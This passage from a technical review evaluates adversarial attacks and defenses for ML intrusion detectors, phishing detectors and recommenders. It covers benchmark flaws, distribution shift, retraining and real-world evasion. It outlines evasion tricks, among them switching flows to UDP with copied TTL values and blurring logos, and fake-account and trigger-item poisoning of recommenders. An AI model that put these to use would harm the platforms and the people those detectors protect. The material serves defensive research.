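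On traffic, adding layers did not improve detection and made the model much less robust. On digits, it made little difference at the smaller budget and helped somewhat at the larger one. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that an image's 784 pixels give an attacker many values to change whatever the network's depth, while 78 traffic features limit the attacker until a deeper network adds complexity.

The traffic results are more convincing than the contrast with images. Simple networks usually classify well over 95% of MNIST digits correctly, so scores of 87% to 91% suggest poor training. A perturbation budget of 0.1 also means something different for a standardized traffic feature than for a pixel.

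Size doesn't explain the pattern, although the deeper networks are also larger. The four-layer traffic network has almost five times as many parameters as the three-layer one and was slightly more robust. The five-layer network has only about 6% more parameters than the four-layer one, yet it detected nothing at the larger budget.

### A small network against adversarially trained ones

In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026), the same researchers, elShehaby and Matrawy, reported about 2,200 experiments on a corrected version of the traffic dataset. They varied the neural networks' depth, number of input features and activation function, which transforms each neuron's output. They attacked the networks with FGSM, PGD and BIM, which is similar to PGD but has no random start.

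Attacks succeeded more often against deeper networks and, in general, against those with more features. Networks with 12 features were an exception, because at some budgets they were easier to fool than networks with 30. They also missed more unaltered attacks. The ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for every negative input, gave the most robust networks.

The recommended design therefore has one hidden layer, 30 features and ReLU, with no adversarial training. elShehaby and Matrawy compared it with adversarially trained networks that had four or five hidden layers and all 123 features. At a budget of 0.5, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against the small network, more than half the time against the deep ReLU networks, and almost always against deep networks with the other two activation functions.

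The comparison doesn't show that simplicity is better than adversarial training, because it changes depth, features and training all at once. The paper doesn't include the obvious baseline, an adversarially trained small network. The same per-feature budget also lets the attacker move a row farther when there are more features. Changing every feature by 0.5 moves a row by an L2 distance of 2.7 with 30 features and 5.5 with 123.

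The small network also raises more false alarms. On unaltered traffic, about 9 in 1,000 of its alerts were false, compared with 0.4 in 1,000 for the four-layer network that used all features, before adversarial training. The published scores imply that about 6% of the test flows were malicious. If only one flow in 10,000 were malicious, the small network would raise about six false alarms for each malicious flow, and the four-layer network would raise about one for every four malicious flows.

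### What the gradient attacks leave untested

elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking. A neuron with a negative input has a gradient of zero, so an attack gets less information about which way to move. If they are right, this is a reason for doubt, and RobustBench excludes defenses without usable gradients for that reason. A search that needs no gradients might find alterations that PGD missed, but neither study ran one. Masking may also be the wrong explanation, since ordinary image networks use ReLU and PGD fools them almost every time.

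The 2026 paper argues that an attacker with full access to the model is stronger than any real one, so a defense that works in this test should work even better in practice. This would follow if PGD found the worst change inside the norm ball and real attackers stayed inside it, but neither is certain. The 2025 paper argues that testing on features also covers attacks on real traffic, since any change to packets ends up as a change to features. But the test covers only packet changes that stay within the budget.

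Both studies also ignore the constraints on valid network traffic, so some of the successful attacks may be impossible. The small network could therefore be more or less robust in use than its score suggests. elShehaby and Matrawy consider gradient attacks impractical against a deployed NIDS. They expect simple changes made without any knowledge of the model to be the more realistic threat, but they didn't test such changes.

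### Voting and watching for probes

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms* (2022), Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras ran five attacks that need no access to gradients on 50,000 malicious flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The attacker learns only whether traffic gets through, and adjusts it after each attempt. The attacks could alter 22 features, mainly timings, by at most 20% each, and had to keep related statistics consistent. These limits make the attacks more plausible, though some of the 22 features describe the victim's replies, which an attacker can influence only indirectly.

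Zhang and colleagues combined three defenses. The first lets traffic pass only if three different neural networks all classify it as harmless. The second is adversarial training on 3.5 million examples generated by FGSM and two related attacks. These examples were not necessarily valid traffic. To look for probing, the third defense stores up to 500 recent flows from each source address, compresses each flow to three numbers, and raises an alarm if a new flow is very close to its 200 nearest neighbours. The table shows the range of success rates over the five attacks.

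| Defense | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (average of the three networks) | 16.7–30.9% |
| Voting | 8.0–13.9% |
| Voting and adversarial training | 8.1–13.4% |
| Voting, adversarial training and query detection | 0–5.7% |

Adversarial training added almost no benefit to voting, and it raised the share of false alerts from 3.6% to 5.7%. The paper's text gives 5.78% as the average success rate after adversarial training, but its detailed results show that the rate fell by 5.78 points, to about 17%.

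Query detection made a large difference because the attacks rely on repeated attempts. Against the undefended networks, the attacks needed between about 360 and 95,000 queries on average, and the alarm usually went off at the 201st query.

Most of what still got through was infiltration traffic, which the detectors often missed even before anyone altered it. Infiltration made up 10.4% of the test flows, and about 55% of it evaded the vote, which comes to 5.7% of all flows and matches the remaining success rate. The detectors caught close to 100% of most other types of malicious traffic. Zhang and colleagues traced the weakness to a timing feature they had removed because an attack might affect it. Restoring it raised infiltration detection to over 97%. Removing features can therefore reduce detection more than the 30-feature result suggests.

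The tests don't include an attacker who knows about the query alarm. Such an attacker might probe from many addresses, or prepare the traffic on a separate model and send it without probing. Adversarial examples made before adversarial training give some idea of the second risk. Of those made against the single networks, 40% to 53% still fooled the retrained versions, and the share was 82% for the vote. Some of these flows would have passed unaltered.

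*Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) describes a defense that slightly alters selected traffic features when it detects signs of reconnaissance, so that an attacker probing the system draws false conclusions from signals such as response times. The paper reports that this prevents evasion without making detection less accurate.

### Recent defenses side by side

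Two defenses from 2026 show how much depends on the choice of test attacks. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, use six different classifiers and give each flow a suspicion score:

$$\text{score} = \alpha H + \beta D + \gamma A$$

H measures the classifiers' uncertainty, D measures their disagreement, and A measures how unusual the flow is. The program learns the weights from examples of the attacks, with one set for gradient attacks and another for attacks that inject or reshape traffic. The system classified traffic 4.5 points more accurately than an adversarially trained ensemble, which did slightly worse than an ordinary one. But its alarm threshold allows 10% of clean flows to be flagged as manipulated, far too many for an analyst to check.

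*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (Nasir, Javed and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to PGD training that depends on how much an attack changes each layer's output. Under PGD attack, the undefended network classified 8.9% of flows correctly, compared with 28.7% after ordinary adversarial training and 33.2% with the new method. All three are worse than random guessing between two classes. The new method recovered about 28% of the accuracy that the undefended network lost under attack.

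Even that may be too favourable, because their PGD takes ten steps of 0.01 in a ball of radius 0.3. It can move only 0.1 from its random starting point and often can't reach the edge. The defended network did worse under one-step FGSM, with 31.5%. The new penalty is also unlikely to explain the improvement, because its learned weights ended at about −19, and a negative weight rewards large changes in a layer instead of discouraging them.

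| Defense | Dataset | Attacks used to train or tune it | Attacks in the test | Were they feasible? | Could the attacker adapt? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | FGSM and two variants | Five black-box attacks | Partly; limits on features | Partly; not to the query alarm | 0–5.7% of attacks succeed |
| Jin and Apostolaki, 2025 | VPN, app and video-call traffic | PANTS | PANTS, Amoeba, BAP | Yes, as packet sequences | Yes | Attack success falls by 52.7% on average |
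| elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, corrected | None in training; design chosen from the test attacks | FGSM, PGD, BIM | Not checked | Only through gradients | Under 30% succeed at ε = 0.5 |
| Olukola and Rahimi, 2026 | A standard intrusion dataset; UNSW-NB15 | Six of the seven test attacks | Seven attacks and two adaptive ones | Mostly changes to features | Yes, in two variants | 4.2% of adaptive attacks succeed |
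| Nasir and colleagues, 2026 | UNSW-NB15 | PGD | FGSM, PGD, transferred examples | Norm ball only | Only through gradients | 33.2% accuracy under PGD |

The evidence in the last three rows comes mainly from attacks that the researchers also used to train, tune or choose the defense, or from close variants of those attacks. The two adaptive attacks on AMDS are a partial exception. Zhang and colleagues and Jin and Apostolaki tested substantially different attacks and did the most to keep them feasible. Five papers are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense* criticizes several earlier defenses on similar grounds. One of those defenses was trained on examples from a single generative network and tested against only one kind of black-box attack.

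Jin and Apostolaki measured how the choice of training attack affects robustness. When they trained their classifiers on Amoeba's examples instead of those from PANTS, robustness improved by 36.9% against Amoeba, 20.9% against PANTS and 7.5% against BAP. Testing with Amoeba alone would have overstated the improvement against BAP about fivefold.

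## Tests across datasets and over time

Most of the detectors described so far were trained on one part of a dataset and tested on attacks built from another part of the same dataset. In use, the data a detector receives can also differ from its training data, which is called distribution shift. The detector may be used on a network with different devices, intruders may use new methods, and ordinary traffic changes over the months. These differences can make it detect fewer attacks even if nobody tries to fool the model.

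Separating the two causes takes several measurements. Let D be the share of malicious flows that a detector catches, on familiar or new data, with or without adversarial changes. The total loss then splits into two parts:

$$D_{\text{familiar}} - D_{\text{new, altered}} = \big(D_{\text{familiar}} - D_{\text{new}}\big) + \big(D_{\text{new}} - D_{\text{new, altered}}\big)$$

When a model is attacked on data that differs from its training data, part of its drop in performance comes from the shift in data and the rest from the attack. Suppose a detector catches 99% of malicious flows on its own network, 60% on another, and 50% there once intruders alter their traffic. The alterations account for only 10 of the 49 percentage points lost. A study that omitted the 60% measurement would attribute all 49 to them.

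### Four small detectors on two unfamiliar networks

In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) trained a decision tree and three tiny neural networks on Edge-IIoTset, which contains traffic from a testbed of industrial and other connected devices. They ran the detectors without retraining on Gotham 2025 (traffic from 104 connected devices) and WUSTL-IIoT-2021 (an industrial control testbed). The three datasets have few fields in common, so the detectors used only 16 yes/no features: four TCP flags, the protocol, and a rough category for each port.

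The main measure was F1, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alerts that are correct. All four detectors scored 0.97 on Edge-IIoTset. With attacks at their natural frequency in the other datasets, F1 fell to between 0.18 and 0.28 on Gotham, where flagging everything would score 0.19, and to between 0.09 and 0.13 on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, where flagging everything would score 0.14. The published precision and recall are enough to calculate how much harmless traffic each detector flagged.

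| Detector | Gotham: attacks detected | Gotham: harmless traffic flagged | WUSTL: attacks detected | WUSTL: harmless traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 57% | 57% | 98% | 99% |
| Feed-forward network | 58% | 36% | 74% | 99% |
| Convolutional network | 46% | 39% | 73% | 98% |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 61% | 34% | 67% | 99% |

On WUSTL-IIoT-2021, every detector was more likely to flag harmless traffic than an attack.

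Hakim and colleagues trace the failure to ports. Detectors can learn that an attack in a particular dataset always uses a certain port, so they replaced port numbers with four categories: none, well-known, registered and dynamic. The detectors then relied on the categories instead. The decision tree's most influential feature was a missing destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of the attack traffic in the source dataset, Edge-IIoTset, but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL-IIoT-2021, the two target datasets.

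This could explain missed attacks, but on WUSTL-IIoT-2021 the tree caught 98% of the attacks, and its problem was false alarms. The dataset doesn't record TCP flags, so Hakim and colleagues filled those four features with zeros, which may have made ordinary traffic look unusual. They acknowledge that they didn't test the effect of the zeros separately.

They also report that changing the class balance can reverse which network looks harder. Under "balanced" sampling, every detector scored better on WUSTL-IIoT-2021 than on Gotham. But judging from the published scores, attacks made up about 37% of the balanced WUSTL sample and only 10% of the Gotham one. F1 rises with the share of attacks even for a detector that flags everything, so the reversal is weak evidence about which network is harder.

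The study tested adversarial robustness on Edge-IIoTset with the HopSkipJump attack, which uses only the detector's decisions. Accuracy fell by 0.44 to 0.45 for the decision tree and the convolutional network and by 0.88 for the other two models. The two least robust models did best on Gotham, while the more robust decision tree did best on WUSTL-IIoT-2021. Hakim and colleagues conclude that robustness is unrelated to generalization, but attacking four models once each on 100 samples isn't enough to show that there is no relationship. None of the models had an adversarial defense. The results do show that a more robust detector can perform worse on a new network.

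Other studies have also found large drops in performance. Hakim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cantone and colleagues, in which four classifiers fell from near-perfect scores to chance level on other datasets, and a 2026 study of connected devices that found losses of up to 30 points.

### Faults in the benchmark data

A detector may also fail on other datasets because its original dataset was too easy or contained errors. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined the raw packets of CICIDS2017, one of the most popular benchmarks. The program that turned packets into flows ended each TCP flow at the first packet with a FIN flag. That flag only means one side has finished sending, so the last few packets of the connection became a separate flow with the same label. These leftover flows made up 25.9% of the dataset.

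Some of the labels were also wrong. The dataset's creators labelled every flow between the attacking and target machines during a certain period as an attack, but many of these flows were failed connections that carried no attack. Engelen and colleagues rebuilt the flows, relabelled the empty ones as attempts, and trained a random forest on each version of the dataset.

| Attack class | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
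|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Slow HTTP denial of service | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Overall accuracy was 0.99 both before and after the corrections, because the affected classes are small. The corrections therefore didn't reveal inflated accuracy, and they made several classes easier to detect. They also showed that the forest had recognized botnet traffic in the original data partly by packets that reset a connection, which are a sign of failed connections.

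*Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) extended the review to CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the successor to CICIDS2017. In *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), models still did well on CICIDS2017 after different software rebuilt its flows, so changing this software may matter less than correcting labels.

Duplicates and features that reveal the label are stronger evidence of inflated scores. Even in the improved version of CICIDS2017, Zaro removed 384,774 of about 2.1 million flows, nearly all of them exact copies of others. If a random split puts copies in both the training and test sets, a detector can classify a test flow correctly by memorizing its training copy. It may also classify the flow correctly after a small perturbation, which would inflate robust accuracy too.

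Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, found that most denial-of-service attacks in CICIDS2017 could be identified simply by the size of the server's reply. All the attacks requested the same web page, so in 97% of them the reply was within 1% of 11,595 bytes. No harmless flow had a reply of that size. A random forest with three features matched the F1 of 0.997 achieved by LUCID, a published neural network with 100 features.

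Such a giveaway raises clean accuracy, but its effect on robust accuracy depends on what the evaluator lets the attacker change. Threat models for network traffic often assume that the attacker cannot change the server's replies. A detector that relied on reply size would then withstand every permitted attack, but it could fail if an attacker targeted a different page.

In UNSW-NB15, the protocol and the time-to-live value, a counter that limits how many routers a packet can cross, separate attacks from harmless traffic with 98% accuracy. Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues let the attacker change both. Flood and colleagues therefore tried a trivial attack that switched malicious flows to the UDP protocol and copied the time-to-live values of harmless ones. It evaded every model every time and needed no gradients. Sheatsley and colleagues' method succeeded on all flows against the neural network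 it was prepared on, but on only 79% against other neural networks and 17% against decision trees. The trivial attack would often be impossible in practice, because many attacks need TCP. But if changing two or three values defeats every detector, the dataset can't show which attack or defense is better.

Some published systems depend on these faults. Flood and colleagues found that CADE, one of the three systems Wang and colleagues used to test their BARS certificates, did worse on corrected data.

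### Altered attacks and unseen attacks

Zaro used corrected data to compare detection of altered versions of known attacks with detection of attack families that were missing from training. To test the missing families, Zaro retrained each detector without one family, such as port scans, and measured how much of that family it caught. Thresholds allowed about 1% false alarms throughout. The first column of results gives detection under the strongest of several attacks with a budget of up to 0.2, enough to roughly double a typical feature.

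| Detector | Altered known attacks | Unseen families, average | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% | 23.5 |
| XGBoost (another tree ensemble) | 99.7% | 40.2% | 59.5 |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% | 65.0 |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% | 71.8 |

In this experiment, unseen attacks reduced detection far more than evasion attempts did. For the two tree models, a weak evasion method can't explain the gap, because Zaro also ran an exact search for evasions within the budget and proved that at least 99.8% of the tested flows had none. The random forest and XGBoost were equally robust to evasion, but XGBoost caught only about half as many unseen attacks as the random forest.

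Detection of a new attack family can vary widely between training runs, which an average doesn't show. The transformer caught 88.2% of unseen botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. Detectors trained only on harmless traffic did even worse, catching 10.5% and 4.6% of unseen attacks on average. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the gap was smaller for the tree models, at 16.5 and 28.1 points, and about the same for the convolutional network, at 67.9 points.

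The trees' robustness may come from their reliance on features the attacker can't control, such as server replies and TCP flags, though Zaro didn't verify this. Those features wouldn't necessarily help with a new kind of attack. None of the detectors had adversarial training, so it is unknown whether it would narrow or widen the gap.

### When the attacker arrives later

Zaro also trained three of the detectors on the earliest 70% of each kind of traffic and tested them on the latest 30%. This experiment includes all the measurements needed to separate the effect of drift, a shift over time, from the effect of the attacker.

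| Detector | Random split: unaltered, altered | Later traffic: unaltered, altered | Loss to attacker, random and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0%, 99.8% | 99.5%, 98.5% | 0.2 and 1.0 points |
| XGBoost | 100.0%, 99.8% | 99.8%, 98.2% | 0.2 and 1.6 points |
| Convolutional network | 99.9%, 90.9% | 96.2%, 80.3% | 9.0 and 15.9 points |

The same attacks did more damage on later traffic, so a random split overstated robust accuracy. False alarms also rose from about 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. The dataset covers only five days, and drift over months could well be greater.

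Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024), in *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift*, studied a longer period with a more realistic attacker. They took traffic from an organization with more than 300 machines and altered the malicious packets themselves, with no knowledge of the detector. One case study covered 8 days and the other 4 years, with 48 detectors in all. Detectors already weakened by drift caught less of the altered traffic than of the same malicious traffic left unaltered. But some changes worked against the attacker. An attacker who can't see the detector doesn't know how drift has moved its decision boundary, so an alteration may push traffic in the wrong direction.

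### Retraining without adversarial examples

A detector weakened by drift can be retrained. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2023) tested whether retraining also hinders attackers. They retrained three detectors each day on a random sample of all CSE-CIC-IDS2018 traffic up to that point, with no adversarial examples. The attacker had full access to a model, but once the detector was retrained, that model was one or two days old. The table shows the share of malicious flows detected under PGD.

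| Detector | No attack | Attacker knows current model | Knowledge one day old | Knowledge two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 100% | 50% | 90% | 86% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92% | 97% | 98% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Retraining removed 79% of the feed-forward network's misses after one day and 72% after two. This is useful protection if attackers can't keep up with the updates. But the experiment measures how well attacks on an old model transfer to a new one, so it doesn't show that the new model is more robust. An attacker with access to the current model might do as much damage as before.

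The support vector machine's complete recovery is surprising. The model is linear and its new training data overlapped with the old, so its weights should have changed only moderately. Yet attacks that had defeated it completely had no measurable effect a day later. A change in data preparation could have contributed, and running the old attacks against several models trained on the same day's data would help test this.

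The convolutional network's accuracy fell to 58%, but that figure exaggerates the damage because elShehaby and Matrawy altered harmless flows as well as malicious ones, and most of the errors were false alarms. They expect retraining to do little against simple changes made without knowledge of the model, the kind that Apruzzese and colleagues tested.

Retraining creates a security risk, because an intruder can plant data for the next update. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) found in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* that methods for detecting either drift or adversarial samples miss the other. To retrain safely, an operator needs to tell the two apart. The researchers' method for doing this showed promise in preliminary tests on network intrusion and Android malware.

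### Adversarial training that improved results on new data

One form of adversarial training did help detectors on unfamiliar data. *Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (Flood, 2025) replaces the norm ball with regions that an expert describes in rules. For example, attacks that flood a web server request a page repeatedly in quick succession, so the time since the last connection between the same two machines should matter more than small differences in packet size. During training, PGD searches the region covered by a rule for flows on which the network breaks the rule, and these flows become new training examples. A verification program then checks whether the trained network obeys the rule everywhere in the region.

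Flood trained a small neural network on denial-of-service attacks from CICIDS2017 and tested it on other data, half of it malicious. The generated traffic in the table comes from attacks that Flood ran under varied network conditions.

| Test data | F1, ordinary training | F1, training with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Denial of service, generated traffic | 0.56 | 0.95 |
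| SSH password guessing, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| FTP password guessing, generated traffic | 0.49 | 0.89 |

A detector that flagged everything would score 0.67, so the one from ordinary training was useless on new data. The rules made it fairly good, and it caught password guessing, which wasn't in the training data but also involves many rapid connections. Much of the gain probably comes from the expert's knowledge rather than PGD itself. The test was also easier than one on an unrelated network, since the same institute produced both public datasets, and the harmless traffic in every test with generated attacks came from CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

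But accuracy on the training data fell from over 99% to between 88% and 96%. An operator with mostly harmless traffic would need to know how many of the errors are false alarms. Even so, Flood suggests that adversarial training can improve both robustness and generalization if the inner search covers the ways real attacks vary.

### Why a recommender defense may depend on the dataset

A developer can't apply a collaborative filtering model unchanged to another dataset, because its embeddings represent particular users and items. The developer can only repeat the training procedure on the new data. The results may depend on the dataset's size, its density (the share of all user–item pairs with a recorded choice), and how unevenly the choices are spread over items.

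The crude recommender from earlier, which places each item at the average position of its buyers, suggests how. Let φ be the number of fake accounts divided by the number of genuine users, d the density, and k the target item's popularity relative to the average item. If every fake account chooses the target, their share of its buyers is

$$\frac{\varphi}{\varphi + dk}$$

If 1% of accounts are fake and the dataset has a density of 1%, the fake accounts make up half the buyers of an average item. At a density of 5%, they make up only 17%. For an item with a tenth of the average popularity, their share at 1% density rises to 91%. Promotion should therefore be easier when data is sparse and many items are unpopular. Platform size has no effect in this formula when the number of fake accounts is set as a percentage of users, as in most of the tests. If the attacker can create only a fixed number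 of accounts, a larger platform is safer.

Real recommenders are more complicated, but the tests by Wang, Lian and colleagues fit the prediction about popularity. Without a defense, their strongest attack raised the exposure of unpopular films more than that of randomly chosen films on all three datasets. The same defense can also behave differently on different datasets, as adversarial personalized ranking did on Yelp and Gowalla. Those two datasets differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference is responsible. To find out, researchers would have to make one dataset sparser step by step, or change its popularity pattern, and repeat the same attack and defense each time.

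A realistic test would also account for time by training on choices made before a certain date, adding fake accounts, and measuring recommendations against later choices. A random split can let the model learn from a user's later choices when predicting earlier ones. The fake-user experiments described earlier add one batch of profiles and don't follow the defended recommender as tastes change and new items arrive. Regular retraining is unlikely to protect the recommender the way it protected the intrusion detectors, because new fake accounts take effect at each update.

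### Distribution shift on images

Image defenses have the same weakness. As Zaro notes, Taori and colleagues compared hundreds of image models in 2020 and found that robustness to artificial perturbations carried over only slightly to natural shifts. In the fog test by Croce and colleagues, the adversarially trained models even did much worse on foggy pictures than the undefended one.

A change of setting can remove more of the input in intrusion detection than in image classification. A foggy photograph still consists of the same kind of pixels, while a detector on a new network may lose whole features, as with the missing TCP flags. NIDS benchmarks are also easier to solve by shortcuts. Flood measured how hard it is to separate the classes in various datasets and found that the NIDS benchmarks were less complex than even simple ones from other fields. Although image datasets have mislabelled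 pictures too, a high clean or robust score on a NIDS benchmark is therefore weaker evidence about new data than a similar score on CIFAR-10.

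## What is known from deployed systems

Experiments can measure how well a defense works against a chosen attack, but only observing deployed systems can show which attacks people use. Few such observations exist. The most detailed study of real evasion is about phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites to steal passwords, and the fullest description of a platform's defenses is about spam on Facebook. The evidence about intrusion detectors and recommenders is mostly indirect.

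### Blurred logos instead of gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for adversarial examples outside the laboratory. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

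They then examined a commercial phishing detector, which uses several image models to compare web pages with those of known brands. In July 2022 it analyzed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent 9,174 to human analysts because it could not classify them confidently. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these to find 100 that could be adversarial examples. The rest were unlike the training data, for instance because a brand had changed its logo.

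The tactics on the 100 pages were simple, and some pages combined several. Twenty-five changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo, 20 used cropping, 16 left out the company's name and 13 left out the logo. Phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used gradients, but a finished page doesn't show how it was made. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

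A defense tuned to gradient attacks could miss many attacks that alter logos. Deleting a logo changes pixels by far more than 8/255, and adversarial training within that bound doesn't guarantee resistance to blurring or cropping. A developer could keep min-max training and have the inner attack blur, crop and restyle logos, but would first need to know that attackers do these things.

The sample also leaves out pages that the detector passed as harmless. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) explains that a detector of this kind scores each page on its best match with a known brand. It treats high-scoring pages as imitations, passes low-scoring pages as harmless, and sends only those in between to analysts. A strong adversarial example would push the score into the harmless range, so no analyst would see the page. The 100 pages are therefore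 only weak evidence that gradient attacks are rare, although they are good evidence that simple tricks are common.

A missed page does harm only if it also fools a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people screenshots of phishing pages that had got past such a detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived almost everyone, including IT experts, while most participants recognized other pages as suspicious. Robust accuracy doesn't capture this difference because it counts every miss equally.

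### What an attack costs

Apruzzese and colleagues also analyzed a 2021 contest in which participants altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams evaded every detector with all ten pages, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

Researchers often use the number of queries to measure the effort behind an attack, and by that measure the winning team's attack took the least. But the two winners relied on detailed knowledge of how web pages work and made their last submission on day 42, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners deliberately waited to see their rivals' results, so the dates exaggerate their effort, but the number of queries clearly doesn't measure it either.

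The contest winners needed about 32 queries per page. The query alarm that Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras tested on network traffic usually went off at the 201st query, so a similar alarm might have missed them. However, the contestants saw exact phishing scores, which an intruder facing a NIDS normally wouldn't see.

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that the hard part of an attack is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognizable trace, rather than optimizing an adversarial example. Berlin therefore saw little reason to prioritize adversarial examples while many attacks of more common kinds already got through. This argument would weaken if AI coding assistants made such a tool easy to build.

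Research on adversarial attacks and defenses has concentrated on images. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on the subject from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% ran their tests on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or intrusion detection. One in five papers included experiments on a real system.

### What practitioners report

Public databases probably miss some incidents. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and found cases of evasion and poisoning that the media had not covered. The number of defenses an organization used depended on its exposure to threats or on how likely it thought an attack was. In the talk *Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security*, Grosse (2024) reports that practitioners who considered evasion irrelevant said that they controlled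 access to the data, that evasion didn't matter for their application, or that they doubted anyone would attack.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a second survey by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, compared the six most studied types of attack with how 271 practitioners use AI. It found that all six could apply in practice, but that research often assumes the attacker has more access than is realistic.

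More recent surveys focus on language models. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from security operations centers (the teams that investigate alerts) at 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for routine work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analyzing incidents. These teams usually complain about false alarms, but with language models the interviewees worried more about missing attacks because staff trusted the model too much. They also repeatedly raised data poisoning and prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that a model reads), although neither was on the interviewers' list of risks. Everyone interviewed had already used language models, so they may not be typical of the profession.

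Earlier studies that Thurner and colleagues cite found that these teams made little use of machine learning because its alarms were unreliable and nobody could test the models well enough for high-security work. A defense that makes alarms less reliable would worsen the first problem.

The other recent figures provide little information about evasion. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed only 12 people and found that professionals with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. In a survey by the security vendor Lakera, the *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), 15% of respondents reported an incident involving generative AI in the past year, most often prompt injection, data leakage or biased output. As late as September 2026, *Beyond Predictable Paths*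 (2026), which deals mainly with AI agents, contrasted the extensive academic literature on AI security with the few documented incidents in operation.

### Fake accounts on real platforms

Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defenses as having four layers. The first looks for automation, such as scripts that post or query in bulk. The second checks whether whoever is posting gained access legitimately, since most malicious activity comes from fake or stolen accounts. The third looks for unusual behavior, such as an account that acts much faster than ordinary users do. Only the fourth examines the content itself, and the deep-learning classifiers that researchers usually attack are most useful there.

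The layers share information. If the evidence against an account is too weak to block it, the system can reduce the number of actions the account may take. Facebook can also respond in other ways, such as banning the user, removing the post, showing a test for bots or waiting. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and so has no clear signal to optimize against. *Facebook Immune System*, an older paper by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes attackers with skilled full-time staff, compromised accounts and worldwide networks of infected machines.

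For a recommender, account screening can keep fake profiles out of the training data, while embedding-based defenses such as adversarial training try to limit the harm from those that remain. If screening removed nine in ten fake accounts, an attacker who created enough to make up 1% of users would be left with about 0.1%. Most of the experiments described earlier started with 1% or more already in the data.

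Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, cite reports that Amazon, Sony and eBay have suffered attacks with fake profiles, and experiments in which researchers manipulated YouTube, Google Search, Amazon and Yelp. Kakkad and colleagues describe a related case, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations and began posting harmful messages within 24 hours because users had sent it such messages. These cases show that people can and do poison live systems without gradients, but not how many extra recommendations fake accounts gained or whether a hardened recommender would have reduced that number.

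### How much a fake-account attacker needs to see

Many published attacks on recommenders assume that the attacker can read every user's history. Yang and colleagues compare 13 earlier attacks and list ten as needing all of these histories. They consider this unrealistic because platforms restrict access to their data and may alter what they release. However, the ten include the random and bandwagon attacks, which rely on overall statistics, such as an item's popularity, that shoppers can often see without access to anyone's history.

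Two other recent attacks use less information about users. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker has only part of the data, such as a public research dataset from the same platform, and trains a substitute model on it. The attacker picks a "trigger" item that is easy to recommend to the intended audience. The fake accounts then choose both the trigger and the product the attacker wants to promote, so the recommender learns to associate the two.

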